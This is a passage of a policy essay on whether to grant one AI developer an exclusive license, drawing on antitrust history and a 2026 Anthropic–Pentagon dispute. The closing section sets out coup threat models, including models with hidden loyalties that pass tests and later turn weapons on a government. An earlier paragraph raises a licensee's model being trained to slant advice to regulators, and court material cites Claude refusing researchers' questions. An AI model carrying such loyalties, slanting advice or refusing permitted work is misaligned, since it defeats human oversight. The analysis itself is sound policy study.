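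AI companies that agree on a minimum safety standard could break competition law if they also promise one another not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they made a similar agreement not to reduce emissions further than the law required.

In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust rules for certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company, Anthropic and Google didn't need one just to talk about safety, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious"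 of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. His suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could let the leading companies slow down together and keep prices high in the name of safety.

Felstead's preferred solution is a law that orders every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies wouldn't be conspiring if they stopped because the law required it. An exclusive license would also solve the problem, since the licensee would have no domestic competitor to make an agreement with, but Congress could get a lawful pause without abolishing competition.

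### If only a foreign rival remained

An extension of the race model suggests when a license would help. In the version where every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Suppose an American developer leads a domestic rival by 0.1, with an enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese rival by 0.3, with an enmity of 1. The domestic rival limits the leader's safety level to 0.2 and the Chinese rival limits it to 0.3, so the leader chooses 0.2. If a license removed the domestic rival, the safety level would rise to 0.3. But if China responded by halving the gap to 0.15, the safety level would fall to 0.15, below the original 0.2, and the license would have made a disaster more likely.

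ChinaTalk estimates that the United States leads China by about nine months, counting models that American companies haven't released. It thinks the United States could slow down and still stay ahead, partly because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. For example, if they advanced at half their usual speed without those models, a six-month American pause would shrink the lead by three months. But they might not slow down immediately, because they could keep learning from models that are already available.

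A licensee would therefore probably have time to pause, but its government might not let it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A president with that view could press a sole licensee to hurry even if the company wanted to wait.

Every frontier developer in the United States has so far had domestic competitors, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos is probably the most relevant case. Amodei said in October that the company had held the model back from February to June, and had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. This suggests that a developer with a comfortable lead may give up some of it to be cautious. However, Anthropic delayed a general release, which is easier than stopping its own research.

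Outside evaluators could record when developers delay training and how far ahead they are at the time. If companies with larger leads over domestic rivals consistently paused for longer, that would support the case for a license. If companies paused only after accidents, however large their leads, removing their rivals would probably achieve little. Investigators could also check whether accidents at different companies had the same causes, which would show how much the number of developers matters.

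A government considering a license could also say in advance which test results would make it order a pause, and whether it would still order one if China were three months behind. If it refused to commit, there would be little reason to expect a licensee to pause.

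## What earlier legal monopolies did

Governments have given single organizations exclusive rights before, usually on conditions meant to protect the public. Four cases show how such conditions worked over decades.

| Holder | Exclusive right | How competitors got in |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Most American telephone service, with the approval of federal and state regulators from 1921 | Regulators and courts admitted rivals from 1968, and a settlement split the company in 1984 |
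| Atomic Energy Commission | American nuclear materials and reactors, from 1946 | Congress allowed licensed private reactors in 1954 |
| Comsat | American participation in the global satellite network, from 1962 | The president approved rival systems in 1984, and Congress ended Comsat's privileges in 2000 |
| East India Company | English trade with Asia, from 1600 | Parliament opened trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833 |

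### How AT&T became a legal monopoly

No single law gave AT&T the American telephone business. Alexander Graham Bell's company first controlled the business through patents, the second of which expired in January 1894. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, about 6,000 independent companies started in the following years, most of them in towns the Bell company had never wired. The country had fewer than 300,000 telephones in 1894 and about 6 million in 1907, when the Bell company owned roughly half of them. But hundreds of towns had two telephone systems that didn't connect, so a shop that wanted calls from all its customers needed two telephones.

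Theodore Vail, who became president of Bell's parent company AT&T in 1907, wanted one national system. He advertised it as "universal service", meaning that every subscriber could reach every other, not that everyone could afford a telephone. He told shareholders that rivals wasted money on duplicate wires and switchboards, and that one regulated company could earn steady returns. AT&T bought many independent telephone companies and refused to connect others to its lines, and in 1913 the federal government sued.

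AT&T settled with a letter from its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, dated December 19, 1913. In this "Kingsbury Commitment", the company promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to let independents use its long-distance lines, and to stop buying competitors when federal regulators objected. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, President Wilson (1913) told his attorney general that the offer was "very gratifying".

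AT&T gave up little by making these promises. An independent's subscribers paid ten cents extra for each long-distance call, could reach only exchanges more than fifty miles away, and couldn't receive long-distance calls from Bell's subscribers. The limit on purchases soon weakened. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* explains that from 1917 AT&T could buy a competitor if AT&T sold the same number of telephone lines to independents elsewhere. If AT&T bought 5,000 lines in one town and sold 5,000 in another, the independents had as many lines as before, but customers in both towns could lose their choice of company.

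Congress lifted the restriction in 1921 with the Willis-Graham Act, which let telephone companies merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. A House committee saw "nothing to be gained by local competition in the telephone business," according to the Center for American Progress' *AT&T and Whatever Happened to Antitrust*. Some states also kept rivals out. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, cites a 1921 Michigan report that defended denying competitors permission to build new lines.

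The commission approved almost every purchase. Broadband Breakfast counts 271 approvals out of 274 requests between 1921 and 1934, while the Center for American Progress gives 223 out of 234 by 1924. The counts conflict, but both put the approval rate above 95%. That looks like regulatory capture, although the commissioners were doing roughly what Congress wanted, and AT&T may not have filed requests it expected to lose. Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939.

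The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate telephone service. According to *Regulation of and Monopolization in Telecom and Media Markets*, its original purpose was to make sure people everywhere could get a telephone at a regulated price. Officials considered the telephone a natural monopoly, so they expected competition to create waste.

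### Telephone service, prices and Bell Labs

AT&T gave regulators much of what they wanted. The share of American households with a telephone rose from about 37% in 1940 to more than 90% in 1970. Rising incomes would have increased it anyway, but regulators also used long-distance revenue to keep local service cheap. AT&T charged similar long-distance rates on busy and quiet routes, which helped rural customers.

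Uniform rates are hard to maintain under competition. Suppose a minute of calling costs AT&T 10 cents to provide on a busy route between cities and 40 cents on a rural one, and three-quarters of all minutes are on the busy route. A uniform price of 17.5 cents covers the total cost. If a rival serves only the busy route, it can charge 12 cents and take those customers, and AT&T has to raise rural prices or lose money. AT&T called this "creamskimming" and used it to justify keeping rivals out. The problem was real, but a government can solve it without a monopoly by charging every telephone company a fee and spending the money on rural service.

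AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, produced the transistor in 1947, information theory in 1948 and the solar cell in 1954. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), it employed about 1% of American scientists and engineers in 1950. AT&T could charge captive telephone customers for research, so it could wait for results. But new technology sometimes reached those customers slowly. Bell's researchers devised cellular telephone technology in 1947, but Americans couldn't buy commercial cellular service until 1983, partly because the FCC took years to allocate radio frequencies.

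### Keeping out other companies' equipment

Bell rented telephones to its customers and didn't let them attach anything made by another company. One forbidden product, the Hush-A-Phone, was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. Its maker complained to the FCC, which sided with AT&T in December 1955. The next year, in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States*, a federal appeals court considered whether the FCC could let a telephone company stop a customer from "conversing in comparatively low and distorted tones". It overturned the FCC's decision, reasoning that customers may use their telephones in ways that help them and don't harm the public.

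In 1968 the FCC ruled for the maker of the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network. AT&T then required customers to put a protective device between the network and any competitor's equipment. Judge Harold Greene, who presided over a later antitrust case against AT&T, wrote in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982) that the government's evidence indicated that these protective devices arrived late and cost too much, and that AT&T didn't require them for identical equipment it sold itself.

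Some independent experts, including a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, had agreed that the network needed this protection. But when the FCC replaced the devices with a system for certifying equipment, the network kept working, and AT&T couldn't prove at trial that the change had caused harm. AT&T had used a plausible safety argument to burden its rivals, and regulators took years to find out that a lighter rule would protect the network.

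### The patent decree of 1956

The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric. AT&T turned for help to the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research. In 1953 the secretary of defense sent the attorney general a letter, written by AT&T, saying that a separation would "be contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". AT&T's general counsel wrote in a memorandum that the attorney general had told him "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case".

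The 1956 settlement, called a consent decree, left AT&T intact but required it to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications and to license its patents. The decree made 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, free for almost anyone to use. Watzinger and colleagues studied what other inventors did with these patents.

They counted how often later patents from other companies cited Bell's, as a sign that inventors were building on them. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners that came from the same year and field of technology and had been cited equally often before 1949. Until 1954, both groups received new citations at about the same rate. From 1955, when the likely terms of the settlement were becoming known, until 1960, Bell's patents received 17% more citations than expected from the comparison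 group.

Small, young companies and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32%, and everyone else by about 6%. Bell had usually wanted access to other companies' patents in return for its own, so newcomers with nothing to trade gained the most from free licenses. Watzinger and colleagues value the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion in today's money, but that assumes nobody would have made them without the decree.

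The study found no increase in citations from telecommunications patents, although 42% of Bell's patents belonged mainly to that industry. Anyone could now use Bell's telephone patents, but Bell's local companies were the main buyers of telephone equipment, and they bought from Western Electric. Citations from General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA didn't rise either. The decree excluded these companies because they already had licensing agreements with Bell. A general boom in electronics should have increased their citations too, so the free licenses probably caused the increase elsewhere.

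A second test counted new patents by companies other than Bell, whether or not they cited Bell's. In narrow fields where Bell had to license at least one patent, the number grew by about 25% more than in similar fields. The increase was about half as large in telecommunications as in other industries, so the decree may have helped a little there. Citations and patents are imperfect measures, because patent examiners add some citations and inventors leave many useful ideas unpatented. The journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), also finds a lasting rise in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

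The decree didn't discourage Bell Labs, whose staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. As a regulated monopoly, AT&T could still recover research costs from its customers. But AT&T seems to have exploited the decree's cut-off date. It could charge royalties on patents published after the decree, and from early 1955 its patents took unusually long to be published.

An AI law that made the leading developer share older models would similarly tempt it to delay. If the developer also controlled the main route to customers, as Bell did, sharing would mostly help companies in other lines of business.

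### The breakup

The government sued AT&T again in November 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service (1984), the government wanted to break up the company so that it couldn't use its monopoly revenues to subsidize competitive services or use its network to obstruct competitors. The two sides settled in January 1982, and Judge Greene approved the settlement that August.

Two former heads of the FCC office that regulated AT&T had testified that the commission had never been able to regulate the company effectively. It was short of money and staff, and it struggled to get information from AT&T. Greene saw evidence that whenever regulators or courts stopped one anticompetitive practice, AT&T moved on to another, so he doubted that any list of forbidden practices would work. He preferred to separate AT&T from its local telephone companies, because a local company that sold neither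 long-distance service nor equipment would have no reason to favor AT&T over its rivals.

Greene also had a political objection. He thought AT&T's managers had mostly been careful not to abuse their position, but nothing guaranteed that their successors would be. He praised Bell Labs, and he favored this form of breakup partly because AT&T would keep the labs.

The breakup took effect on January 1, 1984. Long-distance prices fell, while many local charges rose as the subsidy from long-distance calls shrank. Telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose 19%, mainly because of companies unrelated to Bell. Bell's successors patented less but produced as many top inventions as before. Separating the local companies seems to have done more for telecommunications than free patents had. The local companies remained monopolies for years and later merged with one another, and in 2005 one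 of them bought AT&T.

### Atomic energy

In 1946, Congress gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), control of American nuclear technology. The AEC owned the country's nuclear material and the reactors that produced it. Private companies could run its plants only as contractors. There was no market price to regulate, and scientists needed a security clearance to see much of the research.

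The monopoly didn't stop other countries from building bombs and reactors. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952 even though Congress had cut it off from American research. An AEC reactor generated a little electricity in 1951, but no American power company could own a reactor. By the summer of 1954 the Soviet Union had connected a small reactor to its grid and Britain was building larger ones, and members of Congress feared that America would lose its lead in civilian nuclear power.

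The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Atomic Energy Commission license private reactors. Any company that met the conditions could apply, so this was an ordinary license, though the government had good reason to be strict. Private investors still hesitated, and in 1957 Congress limited how much a reactor's owner would have to pay after an accident. The government kept ownership of nuclear fuel until 1964, which helped it open the power business while keeping control of bomb material. Officials regulating AI would find it harder to separate civilian from military uses, because the same model can write business software and attack a computer network.

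The AEC used its control of information to protect its work. It assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that fallout wouldn't endanger them, and in 1990 Congress apologized to them and offered compensation. The 1954 law added a conflict of interest by making the AEC promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Critics said the AEC neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs between two agencies. An agency that had chosen the only licensed AI developer would face similar pressure, since strict enforcement could make its choice look bad.

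### Comsat and Intelsat

AT&T's experimental satellite Telstar went into orbit in July 1962. Many members of Congress didn't want AT&T to control space communications too, but most didn't want a government agency to control them either. Senators who favored public ownership held up the communications satellite bill until the Senate voted to end debate, which it hadn't done since 1927.

The Communications Satellite Act created Comsat, a private company with a special legal role. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy up to half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. From 1964 Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, the international satellite organization that inspired Forethought's plan for an AGI project. Americans could use Intelsat's satellites only through Comsat, and most had to buy from a telephone company that bought from Comsat.

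The arrangement worked well at first. Intelsat's first satellite carried 240 telephone circuits across the Atlantic in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered most of the world. Intelsat's charges fell steeply as satellites improved. Poor countries that could not have launched their own satellites got international connections through their membership.

Intelsat's members also had to avoid setting up international systems that would do it significant economic harm, and Comsat and Intelsat opposed American companies that wanted to compete. President Reagan nevertheless decided in 1984 that rival systems were in the national interest. PanAmSat, the first private rival, launched a satellite in 1988 but initially couldn't carry ordinary public telephone calls, which were Intelsat's most important business. Congress ended Comsat's privileges in 2000 and pressed Intelsat to become a private company,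 which it did in 2001. Intelsat bought PanAmSat in 2006.

In 1972, the FCC opened satellite communications within the United States to any qualified company. Several companies soon launched satellites, and cable television channels used them to reach the whole country. The global network probably needed a coordinated start, but the American experience suggests that governments could have admitted competitors to it years earlier than they did.

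### The East India Company

In 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants the exclusive right among the English to trade with Asia. Voyages were long and dangerous, and investors wanted to know that other English ships wouldn't arrive first. The original charter lasted 15 years, but later rulers extended it and let the company raise troops and make war.

The company protected its monopoly with loans to the government and gifts to politicians. In 1695 Parliament investigated large secret payments and sent Sir Thomas Cooke, who had run the company, to the Tower of London. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that English customers paid for the company's waste and fraud as well as its extraordinary profits. Many of its employees evaded the monopoly by trading on the side.

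The East India Company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and eight years later the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes there. The taxes paid for more soldiers, and by the early nineteenth century the company had around 200,000. It kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed perhaps millions of people.

Parliament began to take control only when the company ran short of money. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law that created a governor-general and a court in Calcutta. A 1784 law put the company's political decisions under the supervision of a board run by government ministers. But letters took about six months to reach India, so officials there could start a war long before anyone in London could forbid it. The House of Commons impeached the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, for corruption and abuse of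 power, but the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

Parliament opened trade with India to other British merchants in 1813 and trade with China in 1833. The East India Company went on governing India until a rebellion in 1857, after which the British government took over. Parliament ended the company's rule 85 years after its first serious attempt to control it.

### Theories about controlling a monopoly

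**Overinvestment.** In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson explain why a company may overinvest when a regulator limits its profit to a fixed percentage of its investment. If the company invests capital *K* at a cost of *r* per dollar, and the regulator permits a return of *s* per dollar, its profit above its costs is (*s* − *r*)*K*. As long as *s* is higher than *r*, the company gains by using more capital, even when it could do the same work more cheaply with more staff.

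For example, suppose an AI licensee pays 8% a year for capital and may earn 10%. It can serve its customers with either of these plans:

| | Efficient software | Extra data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Yearly spending on engineers | $200 million | $90 million |
| Yearly cost, including 8% for capital | $280 million | $330 million |
| What customers pay, with a 10% return | $300 million | $390 million |
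| Profit above cost | $20 million | $60 million |

The licensee would choose the extra data centers, which cost $50 million a year more and triple its profit. A regulator could prevent this by setting *s* equal to *r*, but it doesn't know *r* exactly. If it set *s* too low, the licensee would earn less than its cost of capital and stop investing.

The telephone companies' choice between undersea cables and satellites fits the theory. AT&T could earn a return on a cable it owned, but the rent it paid Comsat for a satellite circuit was only an expense. It therefore had a reason to build cables even where satellites were cheaper, and the FCC intervened to make sure carriers used both. Western Electric's sales to the local Bell companies also fit the theory, because expensive equipment increased the investment on which those companies earned a return. But AT&T had other motives too, including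 keeping rival manufacturers out. Statistical tests of the theory on electric utilities have given mixed results.

**Bidding for the monopoly.** In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), Harold Demsetz suggested an alternative to regulating profits. Even if only one company can serve a market efficiently, many can compete for the right to do so, and the government should give the contract to whichever promises customers the lowest price. In the earlier example of a billion AI customers, one developer could serve each customer for $30 a year. If several capable developers bid, the winning price should be close to $30, even though the winner would then have no competitors. This requires enough bidders who don't collude, and a service that the contract can describe.

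Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 that the contract is the hard part. Nobody can predict costs and technology for ten years, so the parties have to renegotiate, and by then the city or government depends on the winner. When the contract expires, the incumbent has trained staff, inside knowledge and political connections, and a challenger has to agree with the incumbent on a price for the existing equipment. In Williamson's example, a company won the cable television contract for Oakland, California, by offering basic service for $1.70 a month. It then fell behind schedule and went over budget, and the city accepted worse terms instead of starting again.

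In 1698 England held a sort of auction for the East India trade, in which bidders offered loans to the government rather than low prices to customers. A group of challengers won the right to trade by offering to lend £2 million, far more than the old company offered. But the old company bought a large stake in the new one and kept its ships, trading posts and contacts in India. The two companies competed for a few years and merged in 1709, which restored the monopoly. The old company was hard to replace even after it lost the auction, much as Williamson would have expected.

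Parliament had more success when it opened the market instead of choosing a new monopolist. From 1793 the company's charter came up for renewal every 20 years, and Parliament took away part of the monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833. An expiry date can therefore be useful even if nobody could replace the licensee immediately, because it lets lawmakers admit competitors without repealing anything.

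### Evidence on capture

Carlton and Picker (2014), in *Antitrust and Regulation*, argue that regulators of a single industry are easier to capture than federal judges. These regulators often come from the industry or hope to work in it, while judges hear every kind of case and keep their jobs for life. They still think an agency is better than a court at setting a monopoly's prices, because judges lack the detailed knowledge. They conclude that antitrust law has lowered prices more than regulation has, and that even regulated industries should have as much competition as possible.

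The telephone industry fits most of this pattern. An appeals court overturned the FCC's Hush-A-Phone decision, and in the late 1970s the same court forced the FCC to let the newcomer MCI offer ordinary long-distance calls. But the FCC had already helped competitors with its Carterfone decision, so AT&T hadn't fully captured the agency. Antitrust enforcement wasn't reliable either. In 1956, the Justice Department gave up on breaking up AT&T after the Defense Department intervened.

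### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI regulator would probably have trouble getting information, as the FCC did. The licensee would know far more about its costs and models than any official, and it could propose safety rules that also kept out competitors, much as AT&T did with its protective devices. It could also point to its military work whenever the government considered ending its monopoly.

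Vail's best argument for a monopoly was that telephone customers wanted to be on the same network as everyone they might call. That doesn't apply to AI, because a person who uses Claude can still write to someone who uses ChatGPT. An AI licensee might also be easier to break up than a telephone company in one respect. A court could give five companies copies of the same model weights in a day, which it couldn't do with telephone wires, though it would still have to divide the researchers and computers.

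AI is changing much faster than any of the earlier industries did. The government's case against AT&T took just over nine years from filing to breakup. If the government had sued OpenAI when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, a breakup on the same schedule would take effect in 2032. Fast change can also weaken a monopoly, as when MCI used microwave towers to carry calls without AT&T's long-distance wires. But a new training method wouldn't help an American rival if the law barred that rival from training frontier models.

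None of the earlier monopolists sold a product that their regulators could use for advice. Officials deciding whether a licensee needs another $20 billion of data centers might use its model to check thousands of pages of accounts, which would help with the kind of staff shortage that weakened the FCC. But if the company had trained the model to favor its interests, the officials might repeat the company's arguments without knowing where they came from. AT&T, by contrast, had to ask the Defense Department to send the letter AT&T had written. Officials could check the model's work with an open-weight model that the licensee didn't control, though a much weaker model would miss more.

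Foreign competition would also matter more for an AI licensee than it did for AT&T. No foreign company could offer local telephone service in Chicago without building a network there, but an American business can download a Chinese model in an afternoon. If the government allowed such downloads, they would put a limit on the licensee's prices that AT&T did not face.

The earlier cases suggest that foreign rivals could lead a government either to open up a monopoly or to let it grow stronger. British and Soviet progress on nuclear power helped persuade Congress to let private companies in, while the East India Company used the threat from France to justify its growing army. If an American AI licensee fell behind China, Congress might conclude that the country needed more developers, or the licensee might persuade Congress to ban Chinese models and extend the license.

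## Who controls whom when the government depends on one supplier?

An exclusive license would make the government and the licensee depend on each other, so each could pressure the other. Soldiers, spies and tax inspectors could get frontier AI only from the licensee, which would need the government's permission to keep building it. The licensee could refuse certain work, or hold back a new model until officials dropped an investigation. Officials could threaten to revoke the license or to replace the chief executive.

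If the company usually won its disputes with the government, it could end up directing the state, as the East India Company came to rule Bengal. If officials usually won, they could make the company do things that no legislature had approved, using a model the whole country relied on. The two sides might also cooperate too closely, which, as Forethought points out, would leave fewer independent centers of power.

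No government has yet depended on a single legal supplier of AI, but a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what happens when both sides have alternatives.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use it for offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address.

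In January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, a defense software company, whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worried that a guardrail might stop the software during the next operation. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realized they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative." In March, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, he told CNBC that the Pentagon was "dependent on this one provider who wants to insert their policy preferences" into an operation.

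Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while invoking the Act would treat it as essential. Hegseth also said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns.

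Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

A few hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. He said it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the uses Anthropic had tried to exclude. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* concludes that the terms OpenAI published hardly restrict the government. They forbid "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but they define the limits by reference to laws that were already in force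 when the National Security Agency (NSA) collected the phone records of millions of Americans, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Reason notes that the terms forbid autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control.

OpenAI also said that it would train its models to refuse problematic requests and would have engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. These safeguards might work better than the contract, but an agency could split a surveillance program among many copies of a model, so that no copy had enough information to recognize the program.

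### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the court thought Hegseth acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

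In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government had dropped its claim that the company had a backdoor. Lin struck down the designation under the first law, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

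The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic's training could make Claude refuse an order. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority cited an agency where Claude had refused researchers' questions, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had discussed a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

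The majority's reading could apply to many other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that wouldn't send its employees into a war zone without enough protection would now be a supply-chain risk. OpenAI might also qualify because it promised to train its models to refuse certain requests.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse expects it to grant the request because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile,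 the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's order still blocks the broader bans.

### What the alternatives did

The Pentagon could replace a supplier that refused its terms, but not immediately. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon gave itself until September 30 to stop using the company's products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. This delay may explain why Michael saw no alternative while Hegseth saw many. Other companies had capable models, but the military couldn't switch to them in the middle of an operation. A second supplier protects a government from a sudden refusal only if that supplier's model is already installed and tested.

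Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers. It told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That would be a serious loss, but one the company could survive, since its annualized revenue reportedly reached $65 billion in August. Even Michael accepted that it would keep some of those customers. Semafor quotes him as saying that Boeing could use Claude to build commercial jets, but not fighters.

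However, Anthropic also needed the courts. Hegseth's ban on dealing with the company would have covered Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which all work with the military. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and more than a hundred business customers had asked what the government's measures meant for them. Lin blocked the measures on March 26, before their full effects were clear. Even in a competitive market, a government can take away a company's outside options if it can frighten the company's customers and suppliers.

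Anthropic also benefited from having a product, Mythos, that nobody else had. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials discussed working with Amodei on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told Reason that Trump backs down when an opponent can hit back. Ball has since said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly honored Anthropic's two restrictions. If so, the NSA quietly accepted the terms over which another part of the Pentagon had blacklisted the company.

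Competition didn't preserve those terms across the military, though. Because OpenAI was willing to sign, Anthropic had less power over the state, but its refusal also couldn't protect Americans from surveillance. Understanding AI argues that no contract could have protected them, and that Congress needs to set rules for all government use of AI, whichever company supplies it.

### The same dispute under an exclusive license

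Suppose Anthropic had held an exclusive license when Hegseth made his demand. He couldn't have threatened to use another American frontier model, and Anthropic couldn't have counted on keeping its civilian customers if officials revoked the license.

Which side could hold out longer in a dispute would depend largely on where the models ran. Deployed copies of Claude don't change or stop working on their own, so a government with copies on its own machines could keep using them. If those copies would remain good enough for a year, and the licensee would run out of money three months after losing its license, the government could outlast it. The licensee would have the advantage if the military reached the model only through the licensee's computers and the military's supply system would fail within a week without the model.

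Officials would find it hard to carry out a threat to revoke the license, because they would lose their own source of new models. They could more easily threaten the people in charge, for example by demanding a new chief executive or opening a criminal investigation. Employees who objected could quit, but they would have no other American frontier developer to join. In an open confrontation, the government would probably win. The company would be most likely to gain power gradually, as agencies redesigned their work around its models and lost the staff who knew how to work without them.

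Judges might also be less willing to protect the company. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of interfering in the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court that deferred to the Pentagon when the Pentagon had other vendors would probably be even more reluctant to let its only vendor refuse.

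The dispute could also change the model everyone else used. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that Michael objected to the values Anthropic had trained into Claude as well as to the contract. Officials who dislike a model's values can buy another model in a competitive market, but with a sole licensee they would have to get the values changed. A separate government version would limit the effect on the public, but only if that satisfied officials.

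### Three ways to seize power

In the worst case, a few people could use the licensee's AI to take over the state. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove an old obstacle to coups, the need for many people to cooperate. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers, who can refuse to follow him, but AI systems that replaced them might obey.

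A head of state or military commander could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. Competition among developers does little to prevent this and could make it easier, because the leader needs only one willing supplier. If each of five developers independently had a 60% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A sole licensee could stop the leader by refusing, at least for a while. Even if fear of losing the license cut its chance of refusing to 20%, the leader would be more likely to be stopped than with five developers. But employees across the industry might all object to such an order, which would make the five refusals less independent and a joint refusal more likely.

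**Hidden loyalties.** A model with a secret loyalty to an executive might pass the military's tests, control its drones for a year and then turn them against the government. Rival developers might expose the loyalty first, and buying from several companies limits the damage. If three developers each supplied a third of the army's AI, a hidden loyalty in one company's models would corrupt only a third of the systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments use several independent providers for critical systems, which an exclusive license would rule out for frontier models.

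A small group inside a company or government could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computer networks. Rival developers make this harder only if they have comparable models and sell them to people who could resist the group.

Having a single licensee would therefore make hidden loyalties and exclusive access more dangerous. Its effect on a leader who gives orders openly is less clear, and depends on whether the company could withstand the consequences of refusing.

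### How often would rivals have to stop an abuse?

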